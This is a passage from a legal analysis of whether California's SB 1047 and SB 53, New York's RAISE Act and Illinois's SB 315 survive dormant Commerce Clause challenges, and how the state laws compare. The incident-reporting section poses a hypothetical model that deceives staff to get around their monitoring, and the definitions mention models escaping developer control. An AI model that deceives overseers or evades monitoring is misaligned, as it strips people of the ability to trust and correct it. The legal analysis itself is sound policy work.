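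A law that only set conditions on sale would have covered less than SB 1047, which was also meant to prevent the theft of models before release and harm from models that a company uses only internally. A condition on sale would not address either danger, because neither involves a sale. California could have kept direct duties for developers in the state and applied the condition on sale to everyone else, which would have left a gap only for out-of-state labs that kept their models internal.

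### Art sales and medical waste

Opponents could have found better precedents in the Ninth Circuit than in the Supreme Court. A 1976 California law entitled artists to 5% of the price when their work was resold in California or by a California resident. Artists sued Christie's, Sotheby's and eBay for unpaid royalties. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc.* (2015), the Ninth Circuit gave the example of a Californian with a second home in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. The law required a royalty even if the sculpture, the artist and the buyer had never been in California. Relying on *Healy*, the court held that California could not regulate sales in other states merely because the seller lived in California. A dissenting judge would have let the state require its own residents to pay.

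Under this ruling, a lab's San Francisco headquarters alone might not let California regulate a data center in Texas or a sale in Ohio, just as the seller's home was not enough in the art case. The lab would still have had difficulty using the ruling against most of SB 1047, since its staff would do most of the regulated work in San Francisco.

The Ninth Circuit's *Daniels Sharpsmart, Inc. v. Smith* (2018) is closer to the situation of a lab outside California. California required companies to incinerate certain medical waste produced in the state, even if they took it to a state that allowed other treatments. The court upheld an order barring officials from enforcing this rule against a disposal company for what it did in other states. It thought the company would probably show that California was trying to control transactions after the waste had left the state. It also held that the officials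 did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear.

A Texas lab could have argued that if California may not regulate its own waste after it leaves the state, it may not regulate a model before it arrives. But the court saw no sign that the treatment of waste in other states had any effect in California, whereas a model that its developer trains carelessly in Texas and then offers to Californians could affect them directly. This answer would have been stronger if SB 1047 had tied every kind of critical harm to California.

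Both rulings rested on the broad language in *Healy* that the Supreme Court has since narrowed. In *Flynt*, California argued that the pork decision had undermined them. The Ninth Circuit distinguished both rulings and chose not to decide whether they were still good law, but it declined to extend *Daniels Sharpsmart*, "especially in light of" the pork decision. On 12 January 2026, the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, according to its docket for *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025). That refusal sets no precedent.

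The two cases therefore still stand, but with less authority than before. An enlarged panel of the court decided *Sam Francis*, and ordinary three-judge panels must follow it unless they find it clearly irreconcilable with a later Supreme Court decision. The court is cautious, though. In January 2026 the Ninth Circuit (2026) refused to apply the dormant Commerce Clause to cannabis licensing rules in Washington State and Sacramento that favored local residents. Cannabis is a special case because federal law forbids the trade, but the judges began from the Supreme Court's advice to use "extreme caution" before striking down a state law on this ground.

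Since the pork case, at least one court outside the Ninth Circuit has used the rule against extraterritorial regulation to strike down a state law. Perault and Ramaswamy report that in 2025 the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, struck down a Minnesota law that regulated what drug manufacturers charged wholesalers, even in sales outside the state, if the drug later reached a Minnesota customer. The decision shows that courts still apply the rule, but it is less useful against SB 1047 than it may appear. Like the milk and beer cases, which the Supreme Court took care to preserve, it concerned price controls, and a safety protocol does not set prices.

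### State rules for online services

Some courts limited state regulation of the internet more than they had limited state regulation of milk or beer. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), a federal trial court struck down a New York law that made it a crime to use the internet to send minors certain sexual material. The court reasoned that anything on the internet is available everywhere and that a publisher cannot keep New Yorkers out, so New York was in effect regulating publishers in every other state. If each state did the same, a website would have to obey all of their laws at once.

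Law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argue in *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* that this reasoning depends on technology that has since changed. Websites now routinely determine their users' locations for advertising, fraud detection and legal compliance, and can show different content to people in different states. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit let California require captions on online news videos partly because CNN could offer them to Californians alone. An online company is then in much the same position as a manufacturer that ships to several states and must learn each one's rules.

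Goldsmith and Volokh's argument works for a chatbot or a paid service that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can refuse users in California. It does not extend to a model whose weights anyone can download and pass on, for which the description of the internet in *Pataki* is still fairly accurate. Goldsmith and Volokh also defend state laws only if they excuse a company that makes reasonable efforts to keep the forbidden material out of the state. SB 1047 had no such excuse, so a foreign developer would have gained nothing by telling Californians not to download its weights.

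In 1987 the Supreme Court remarked that it had struck down state laws for subjecting businesses to inconsistent regulations, and some lower courts turned that remark into a separate test. Goldsmith and Volokh doubt that this test survived the pork decision. They point out that any company operating in several states already deals with scores of inconsistent rules.

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, still treats inconsistent state rules as one way to burden interstate commerce if the regulated activity is "inherently national". It held that gambling is not. The case is stronger for freight trains, because operators cannot change a train's length at every state line. The Supreme Court drew the same distinction when it observed that "[p]igs are not trucks or trains". Frontier AI lies somewhere between gambling and freight trains, but SB 1047 alone would not have made the rules inconsistent.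 A developer can write one protocol that satisfies several states unless one of them forbids what another requires.

### Whether AI is different from pork

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, made the most direct attempt to distinguish the pork decision. In *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), his testimony to a House subcommittee on 18 September 2025, he argued that "a pig is a pig" whatever the rules on its housing, whereas a model trained under one state's rules will differ from a model trained under another's. A training run can last for months and is expensive, so a lab cannot train a separate model for each state. Any change that one state requires therefore also reaches people in every other state. Frazier concluded that the development of frontier models is a matter for the federal government and that states should regulate how people use them.

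He is largely right about training. A pork processor can keep meat bound for California on a separate line, while a lab that changes its base model changes it for everyone. But his description does not fit most of SB 1047, because a developer can write a protocol, hire an auditor and protect its weights without altering what the model learns. The bill's duty of reasonable care might have forced changes to the model, though a lab could have made many of them after the main training run, or added safeguards around the model.

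The legal step is also harder than Frazier suggests. In explaining why the burden in the pork case was too small, four justices noted that a farmer could house all his pigs as California required, separate the pigs meant for California, or leave the California market. Frazier has shown that the second choice is expensive for a lab. But a lab could still follow California's rule everywhere or leave the state's market, and under *Exxon* a company has no right to keep the business model it prefers. The burden on the rest of the country should be weighed against the law's benefits, but it does not turn a rule about what a company may offer in California into a rule about conduct elsewhere.

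Perault and Ramaswamy make a more careful case, accepting that states may regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders. But they still state the rule against extraterritorial regulation in the words of *Healy*, and they attribute the view that it is no longer a separate rule to "some commentators". This understates the effect of the Supreme Court's 2023 decision. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes the decision as narrowing the doctrine, and Goldsmith and Volokh conclude that no separate test of extraterritoriality is left.

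Two of the essay's examples are stronger than its general rule. In the first, AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions with no territorial limit, would have imposed duties on a Washington State developer that does no business in California. SB 1047 had the same flaw, and the Supreme Court left this kind of application open to challenge. In the second, a developer who publishes a model's weights might be liable in New York because a stranger used the model there, even if the license prohibited that use.

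Proposition 12 is easier on pork farmers than SB 1047 would have been on AI developers. It applies to the business that knowingly sells the meat in California, so a farmer does not violate it when a distributor sends his pork there without his knowledge. SB 1047 would have placed its duties on the developer, wherever the model ended up. To stay close to the pork decision, a state would have to put more responsibility on the local company that offers the model, even though that company usually knows much less about how the developer trained and tested it.

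## Weighing burdens on interstate commerce against local benefits

A state law can treat out-of-state businesses fairly, stay within the limits on the state's reach, and still fail under Pike balancing. Andreessen Horowitz's first constitutional objection to SB 1047 was that it failed this test. A majority of the Supreme Court kept the test in the 2023 pork case, but challengers rarely win under it when a law does not favor local businesses.

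### The test and the case behind it

The Supreme Court set out the test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). If a law regulates evenhandedly to serve a legitimate local public interest and affects interstate commerce only incidentally, courts uphold it unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits", meaning the benefits the state claims for the law. How much burden a court will tolerate depends on the kind of local interest and on whether the state could serve it equally well with less effect on interstate commerce.

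Bruce Church, a company that grew cantaloupes at Parker, Arizona, packed them 31 miles away in Blythe, California, in boxes bearing the California packer's name. An Arizona official, acting under a law against deceptive packaging, ordered the company to pack the melons before they left the state. The company had no shed at Parker, and building one would have cost about $200,000 and taken months, while a crop worth $700,000 was about to ripen. The melons were unusually good and Arizona wanted credit for them, though the existing packaging deceived nobody. The Court accepted Arizona's interest as legitimate but found it too "tenuous" to justify making the company build a plant it did not need.

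The Court added that the nature of the burden mattered more than its size, because it was especially suspicious of laws that make companies do work in the state when they could do it more efficiently elsewhere. It also noted that Arizona's order was not a safety law, a field in which it had long accepted local regulation. SB 1047 differed from the order on both counts, because it was a safety law and would not have required any work to be done in California.

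Courts can strike down a state law even if its purpose is safety. In 1959 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois rule that required an unusual type of mudguard on trucks. The mudguards cost as little as $30 per vehicle, but changing them at the state line could take two to four hours and was dangerous.

### The argument against SB 1047

In its August 2024 letter, Andreessen Horowitz made an argument with three premises:

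1. A state law is unconstitutional if it substantially burdens interstate commerce in excess of its local benefits.
2. The burdens of SB 1047, "including on interstate commerce", are tremendous.
3. Its benefits to California are essentially nil.

If all three premises were true, the bill would have been void. But the first leaves out the word "clearly". Under the actual test, a law survives if its burdens and benefits are close, or if nobody can tell which is greater. The second counts burdens of every kind, although only those on interstate commerce matter.

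The firm also wrote, correctly, that a majority of the Supreme Court had recently reaffirmed the test, but the pork producers who relied on it in that case lost.

### How the justices divided over pork

The Supreme Court split over whether judges can weigh the burdens and benefits of a law like Proposition 12, and whether the producers had described a substantial burden on interstate commerce. To win, the producers needed five justices to agree with them on both points.

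| Justices | Can courts weigh the two sides? | Did the producers allege a substantial burden? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the lower court reconsider |

Six justices thought courts could weigh the burden against local benefits, and five thought the burden was substantial. Only four thought both, so the producers lost five to four.

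Justice Gorsuch wrote that comparing farmers' costs with Californians' moral objections was like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. He thought such choices belonged to voters, and that an industry wanting a uniform national rule should ask Congress for one. Chief Justice Roberts answered that courts often have to weigh unlike things, such as clean streets against the freedom to hand out leaflets. Justice Sotomayor agreed with Roberts on that point but wrote that a challenger must show a substantial burden before a court weighs anything, and that the producers had not shown one.

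Justice Barrett's position was narrower than Gorsuch's. She thought Pike balancing usually made sense, because a burden that falls heavily and inexplicably on outsiders may indicate hidden discrimination. But a court can only weigh things it can compare, and in her view California's interest in keeping inhumane products out of its markets "cannot be weighed on a scale opposite dollars and cents". She would have let the producers' suit proceed if the burdens and benefits had been comparable.

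Writers on both sides of the AI debate have misread this vote. Perault and Ramaswamy, in their 2025 essay for Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that a majority had found the burden insufficient and that the four dissenters would have struck the law down. In fact, only four justices found the burden insufficient, and the dissenters would have sent the case back for the burden to be weighed against the local benefits. On the other side, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025) that the main state laws on frontier AI would survive, citing Gorsuch's remark that policy choices usually belong to the people. But that remark comes from a part of the opinion that only three justices joined.

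Barrett's reasoning would have protected SB 1047 less than it protected Proposition 12. The bill was meant to prevent deaths and property damage, and governments routinely put a dollar value on both when they regulate cars or air pollution. The bill also used a $500 million figure to define some of the harms it covered. If Barrett had accepted that these benefits could be compared with economic burdens, a challenger who could show a substantial burden might have had five votes for weighing the two, but would still have had to prove the burden clearly excessive.

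### Burdens on commerce and burdens on companies

SB 1047 would have passed the early steps of the test fairly easily. It treated in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and protecting people from mass-casualty attacks is clearly a legitimate state interest. Its effects on other states were probably "incidental" in the legal sense, except perhaps its effects on developers with no business in California.

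The burden is harder to assess. In the Maryland gas station case, the Court held that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular companies or their preferred ways of operating. Most of the burdens in Andreessen Horowitz's letter fell on particular companies. The firm complained that start-ups would have to hire expensive outside lawyers and auditors, and that auditors had no standard measures of AI safety. It also objected to a certification under penalty of perjury, which the legislature removed two weeks later.

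The firm's own figures suggest that few start-ups would have been covered at first. It counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, the bill's lower threshold for fine-tuning: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. It predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year, since training compute was growing about fourfold annually. It also noted that many start-ups had raised more than $100 million. But the bill's cost threshold applied to the computing power used to train one model, and start-ups also have to spend the money they raise on staff, offices and serving customers.

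Two of the bill's provisions could have burdened the interstate market itself. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have let courts order them to shut down a model already in use. A shutdown would have cut off a hospital in Ohio that relied on the model, along with users in California. A challenger could have argued that this burdened commerce in every state, even if shutdowns were rare.

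Some of the cost of complying with SB 1047 would probably also have reached customers in other states, because AI companies generally sell the same model nationwide at the same price. Gorsuch noted that the pork producers had not shown that consumers outside California would pay for Proposition 12, so a lab challenging the bill would have had a better case than they did on this point.

Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI companies lack the choices pork farmers had. They say a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot keep the model out of one state, a safety protocol cannot cover only the risks in New York, and a company cannot pass costs on to people who use its product for free. The point about published weights is strong, but the one about free products is weaker because the companies that offer them also sell subscriptions and business services. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that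 a court might treat giving a product away as just another preferred way of operating.

Roberts would have taken the point about model weights seriously. Gorsuch had objected that Roberts's approach would endanger ordinary state bans on horsemeat, fireworks and plastic bags. Roberts replied that Proposition 12 was different because it allegedly forced compliance even on farmers who did not want to sell in California, since pork from different farms mixes in the supply chain. A developer is in a similar position when third parties bring its published model into California.

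Developers of hosted services could not have relied on this reasoning, because they can block users in California. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that courts have begun to judge claims of undue burden differently because modern platforms can adapt their products to each state. The trial court that called the burdens "extreme" in the 1997 internet case from New York assumed that websites could not do this.

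### What the duties would have cost

Andreessen Horowitz called the burdens tremendous without giving a dollar estimate for compliance. The figures that Perault and Ramaswamy cited a year later concern other legislation. A California legislative committee estimated that AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, might cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A study of Europe's privacy law found that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones. Neither is a good guide to what safety duties would cost a handful of frontier developers, because AB 1018 covered a much wider range of software and Europe's privacy law applies to small businesses that SB 1047 would have exempted.

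Bullock gives no figure for the cost of SB 53, but he describes it as a light transparency law requiring safety protocols "of the sort that every frontier developer already creates and publishes". If he is right, the protocols add almost nothing to developers' costs, because a court should count only what a law makes companies do beyond their existing practice. His description leaves out the law's reports to the state, but these should also cost little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

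SB 1047 would have added more, including annual outside audits and the capability to shut a model down. The pork case gives a rough sense of how large the added costs would have had to be to matter. The producers there estimated that Proposition 12 would raise farm production costs by 9.2% and require $290 million to $348 million in new capital. For a model that cost $100 million to train, a 9.2% increase would be $9.2 million. If five developers had split the producers' estimated capital costs equally, each would have paid $58 million to $70 million. The Court set no minimum, and the five justices who found a substantial burden also considered how widely the costs would spread. But a lab that could show only the cost of an audit and a few compliance staff would have had a weaker case than the producers.

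Delaying a model's release could have cost a developer much more than paperwork. A model that brings in $1 billion a year earns about $83 million a month, which could exceed the cost of years of audits. But developers already test their models before release, so a challenger would have needed evidence that SB 1047 required longer tests than the company would have run anyway.

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), of Andreessen Horowitz, have since acknowledged in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to weigh the costs and benefits of state AI laws well. They see this as a problem with how courts apply the test, but it is a bigger problem for companies that sue, because a law stands unless the challenger shows that its burden is clearly excessive.

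### What California would have gained

Andreessen Horowitz thought SB 1047 would bring almost no benefit because federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction or biological weapons, or to carry out large cyberattacks. But those laws punish attackers, while SB 1047 dealt with the precautions developers take before an attack, much as states have fire codes even though arson is a crime. Criminal law helps even less if a model causes a disaster while acting with little human oversight, because there may be no attacker to punish.

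A better argument is that the required procedures might not have made anyone safer. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that protocols, audits and disclosures have no clear connection to safety, and that staff who assess catastrophic risks have less time for everyday ones. This is a reasonable worry about paperwork, but it applies less well to SB 1047's requirement to protect models from theft or its ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

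The firm's two main claims are also in tension. The duties could be very burdensome only if they required many precautions that developers would not otherwise take, and some of those precautions would probably have prevented some harm. Supporters face a similar difficulty. If the labs were already taking the precautions, the bill would have burdened them little, but its only added benefit would have been to stop a company from dropping the precautions later under commercial pressure.

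A challenger could also have argued that much of the benefit was not local. The bill counted disasters anywhere, except in its item on critical infrastructure. When the Court struck down the Illinois takeover law in 1982, it gave Illinois no credit for protecting shareholders in other states. By the same reasoning, California could not have counted lives saved in Florida as a local benefit.

Protecting Californians' lives could have counted as a local benefit of SB 1047 even if the disaster began outside the state. A pandemic that starts in Chicago can kill people in Los Angeles, so preventing it benefits California even though other states benefit as well.

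A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether a court counts only California's losses or the whole country's. Suppose that SB 1047 had imposed $50 million a year in costs on interstate commerce, and that the disaster it aimed to prevent would kill 10,000 Americans. At $10 million per life, the loss would be $100 billion. About 12% of Americans live in California, so if deaths were spread evenly, the state's share would be $12 billion. If a court counted only that share, the bill would have broken even by reducing the chance of such a disaster by about 1 in 240 each year. If it counted the whole country's losses, a reduction of 1 in 2,000 would have been enough.

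All of these inputs are assumptions, and nobody knew how much the bill would have reduced the risk. Newsom's complaint that the bill lacked an empirical basis is fair here. But the same uncertainty makes "essentially nil" impossible to support, and the bill would have been unconstitutional only if its burdens clearly exceeded its benefits.

A court that counted only California's share of the benefits would also have had to choose carefully which costs to count. In the pork case, four justices said that the dormant Commerce Clause does not address higher prices that a state's own consumers pay under a law they adopted. Most frontier developers are in California, so part of the cost of SB 1047 would have fallen on the state's own companies and customers.

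A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a burden. Jordan (2025), in *What on Earth Is a Burden on Interstate Commerce?*, points out that states disagree about which effects are burdens and which are benefits, and that the Constitution contains no obvious principle for settling the disagreement. If safety tests delay a powerful model by two months, an investor in Texas may see only a loss, while a Californian who fears the model may see the delay as the purpose of the law.

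### Challenges since the pork decision

Before 2023, the Supreme Court had rarely struck down even-handed laws under this test. In the pork case, it said that only "a small number" of its decisions had invalidated laws that seemed genuinely nondiscriminatory, and many of those concerned trucks or trains. It added that it had never used the test to strike down an even-handed restriction on selling an ordinary consumer product within a state.

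Legal Planet's *Has the Supreme Court Declared Open Season on Interstate Commerce* (2023) compares the Supreme Court's pork decision to a flashing yellow light, warning lower courts to be very careful before striking down a law of this kind. Critics of state regulation have also noticed this caution, and the International Center for Law & Economics' *Comment State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) complains of a "clear trend of judicial reticence". Justice Kavanaugh was more hopeful for challengers, writing in his separate opinion that better-pleaded claims could succeed, or at least survive an early motion to dismiss.

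The Ninth Circuit, which would have heard an appeal over SB 1047, has given challengers little encouragement. In the pork case, it held that "laws that increase compliance costs, without more, do not constitute a significant burden". The Supreme Court affirmed its judgment, although five justices took a more generous view of the producers' claim. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a second lawsuit against Proposition 12, brought by Iowa's pork producers, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. The Ninth Circuit also rejected the cardroom owners' burden claim in *Flynt* in 2025. The state won all three cases, though they do not establish a success rate.

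AI companies have begun to bring Commerce Clause claims. In April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists Commerce Clause and free speech claims in the suit. The Justice Department relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection when it announced that it was seeking to join the case.

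### The likely result for SB 1047 and SB 53

A general challenge to SB 1047 under Pike balancing would very probably have failed. In the Ninth Circuit, a company's spending on lawyers, auditors and protocols would have looked like ordinary compliance costs. If a judge had still weighed the law's burdens against its benefits, the company would have had to prove that those costs clearly exceeded the value of reducing a risk that neither side could measure.

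A narrower challenge would have had a better chance. A developer with no business in California could have argued that the bill should not apply to it because California would lose little protection by exempting it. A company under a court order to withdraw its model nationwide could have pointed to the loss to customers in other states. Even then, if the state had good evidence that the model was dangerous, its interest would have been far stronger than Arizona's interest in protecting the reputation of its melons. A win for either company would probably have limited how California applied the bill and left the rest in force.

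SB 53 is easier to defend than SB 1047 because it leaves out the provisions most likely to disrupt commerce in other states, such as the ban on releasing a dangerous model. Its benefits are probably smaller, since publishing a safety framework does less to prevent a disaster than keeping a dangerous model off the market. That should matter little in court, because a challenger has to show a substantial burden on interstate commerce before a judge considers the benefits. A developer that already writes and publishes a safety framework would struggle to show that burden.

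## The objection to fifty different state laws

If every state regulated frontier AI differently, a developer would have to follow fifty sets of rules for a single model, which critics call a patchwork. A state law can add to this problem even if it is constitutional and sensible on its own. Courts rarely strike down a law merely because it differs from another state's, but legislators can still consider the burden.

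The word "patchwork" covers three situations:

- Duplicate duties, where two states require the same thing and a company does the same paperwork twice.
- Duties that differ in strictness, where one state demands more than another or wants it sooner.
- Contradictory duties, where one state requires what another forbids.

A company can deal with differences in strictness by following the strictest rule everywhere, though that may be expensive. This does not work for contradictory duties, because neither rule is a stricter version of the other. It also does not remove duplicate duties, though sending a second copy of a report takes little work.

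### Three deadlines for reporting an incident

SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. California's SB 53 gave them 15 days, and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* returned to 72 hours. Both enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and developers can send that urgent report to the police or another suitable authority.

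Suppose a developer discovers at 9 a.m. on 1 June that its model has been deceiving staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely but puts nobody in immediate danger. The developer must report this to New York by 9 a.m. on 4 June and to California by 16 June. SB 1047's deadline would also have been 4 June. A developer that reports to both states by New York's deadline complies with both laws.

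A company that follows the stricter rule has three days to work out what happened, instead of the fifteen California allows. Both states make this easier by asking for little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies, and by accepting an amended report later.

The deadlines also start at different times. California counts from the discovery of an incident, while New York counts from when the developer determines that one has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. If a developer's staff have good evidence of an incident on 1 June but confirm it only on 10 June, the developer might argue about which date applies in New York. Reporting by 4 June avoids that argument and also meets California's deadline.

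### What a contradiction would look like

Two state laws could conflict so directly that a developer could not obey both, however careful it was or however much it spent. One state might require developers to publish the full results of their biological weapons tests, including the model's answers, while another might ban publishing anything that would help someone build such a weapon. Any report complete enough to satisfy the first law would break the second.

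Even then, if the ban covered only publication to readers in the second state, the developer could comply with both laws by blocking those readers. It would have to break one of the laws if the ban applied wherever the developer published, or if the conflicting rules concerned something a company does once for the whole country, such as training its base model.

Three states have enacted frontier safety laws, and none contradicts another in this way. The third is Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws mostly require developers to write, publish and report things. The main acts they prohibit are misleading the public about catastrophic risk, retaliating against whistleblowers (in California and Illinois) and operating in the state without filing a disclosure statement (in New York and Illinois). No state requires a developer to do any of these.

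The three laws would prevent most of the imagined conflict, because each lets a developer redact its published documents where necessary to comply with any federal or state law. If another state banned the publication of dangerous test results, the developer could remove them from its California report, as long as it described and justified the redaction as far as it safely could. The clause covers only published documents, so a state could still create a conflict by forbidding developers to tell other governments about an incident, though none of the three has done that.

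### The prediction made in 2024

In February 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* that SB 1047 risked "setting a precedent for a fragmented regulatory landscape" because California often sets the tone for other states. ITIF wanted national standards that would prevent states from writing their own. Two months later, CalChamber described the landscape as "already-fragmenting".

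ITIF also found that the bill itself could impose contradictory requirements. The first version required some developers to implement all guidance from NIST and a new state office, along with applicable standards from other bodies and industry best practices. These sources could have conflicted with one another. The final text mostly removed the problem by requiring developers only to consider such guidance.

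An obvious reply to the wider objection was that one state's law is not a patchwork. The law firm Covington wrote on its blog Inside Global Tech in September 2024 that SB 1047 would join one other landmark state law on AI, Colorado's act against algorithmic discrimination. The two measures covered different subjects, so a developer would not have faced competing rules on catastrophic risk. This reply answers CalChamber's claim about the present better than it answers ITIF's forecast, because a patchwork builds up one law at a time and a legislature that considers the problem only after a second law passes will already have contributed to it.

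ITIF was right that other states would follow California. New York did so within three months of SB 53 and Illinois the following July, while Massachusetts and Michigan have considered similar bills. But the later laws are too much like California's to be called "fragmented." Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the bill ITIF was writing about, so ITIF's forecast was never tested directly. The states copied SB 53, a much lighter law, and they might have found it harder to agree on SB 1047's heavier duties.

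### The three laws compared

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

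GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check the companies' claims. The resulting evidence is supposed to inform later policy.

New York and Illinois adopted the same structure and, in many places, the same sentences.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
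|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same thresholds; only models developed, deployed or operating in New York; exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges | Same thresholds |
| What developers must publish | Transparency report for each new model; large developers also publish a safety framework | Same | Same, plus a redacted copy of an annual outside audit of large developers |
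| Ordinary incident reports | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Urgent incident reports | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
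| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure filing from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

The biggest difference is the annual audit that Illinois requires. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and how strong its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Nothing in California or New York law forbids such an audit, so a company can satisfy all three states by hiring an auditor for Illinois.

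Once all of the Illinois act's duties are in force, a developer that meets them will also have done most of what California and New York require. The act has New York's short deadline and disclosure filing, California's protection for whistleblowers, and audits that neither state requires. A few requirements still differ. For example, New York requires a developer's framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase that California's law does not contain.

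Complying with all three laws also involves less duplicate work than one might expect. Each lets a company include its transparency report in a larger document, such as the system card that developers commonly publish with a new model. One system card can serve all three states, although Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable.

### Two outside comparisons

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared six state bills with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a set of international commitments by AI companies and a proposal by Anthropic. All of them included a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The study concluded that governments were converging on how to regulate frontier models but diverging on which models and dangers to cover.

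The statutes support the first conclusion. The second is true mainly of the comparison with Europe, where the strictest duties start at 10^25 operations and the relevant risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Some of the remaining divergence comes from SB 1047, which never became law, and from Michigan's pending bill. The three enacted laws share the same computing and revenue thresholds, and their definitions of catastrophic risk are nearly word-for-word the same.

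CSIS also makes several mistakes about the statutes. It gives Illinois's ordinary reporting deadline as 15 days instead of 72 hours, which wrongly makes New York look like the exception instead of California. The study has SB 53 starting in January 2027, a year late. It also suggests that outside evaluators could face penalties for breaking their obligations, but the Illinois act's civil penalties for failed audits apply only to large developers.

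CSIS makes an understandable mistake in describing SB 53 as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic information about new models, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty in SB 53's main chapter applies only to large developers, so the state cannot use it to enforce the smaller developers' duties.

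*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, accurately groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and he argues that it holds developers to their safety commitments. The statutes support that argument, at least on paper, because in all three states a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. But since the company writes that framework, a cautious lawyer may advise it to promise less.

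Lawyers disagree about whether to call the state laws a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) found "the same core regulatory template" in all three states. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis for the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues wrote that Illinois had added to "an emerging patchwork". Both descriptions are defensible, because the Illinois act uses California's template and adds a costly duty to it. Neither analysis gives much support to the claim that developers face incompatible rules.

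### How the laws became so similar

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act considerably tougher than the one later enacted. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), it required developers to implement "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of disasters that would kill over 100 people or do over $1 billion of damage. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* puts its maximum penalties at $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones.

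California enacted SB 53 that September, and New York's governor then negotiated changes to her state's bill. The amendment repealed and replaced the original article. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), California's language replaced much of the text, and New York dropped its $100 million threshold for training costs. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which the other states moved toward one mild version once it had become law.

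Illinois deliberately used the same template. Its governor, JB Pritzker, said at the signing that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation". Springfield Business Journal reported that the law furthered a push for a national framework led by the states. Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, called the three laws "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set".

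The copying was selective, however. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added an annual audit requirement to SB 53, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois then enacted an audit requirement that starts two years earlier than California had planned. A common template makes it easy for a state to add a duty that another has rejected, and developers end up following the state that added the most duties.

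### Using a federal standard to satisfy a state law

The states also prepared for a federal standard that does not yet exist. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document. After that, complying with the document satisfies the state's reporting duty, even if the developer reports only to the federal government, and failing to comply violates California law.

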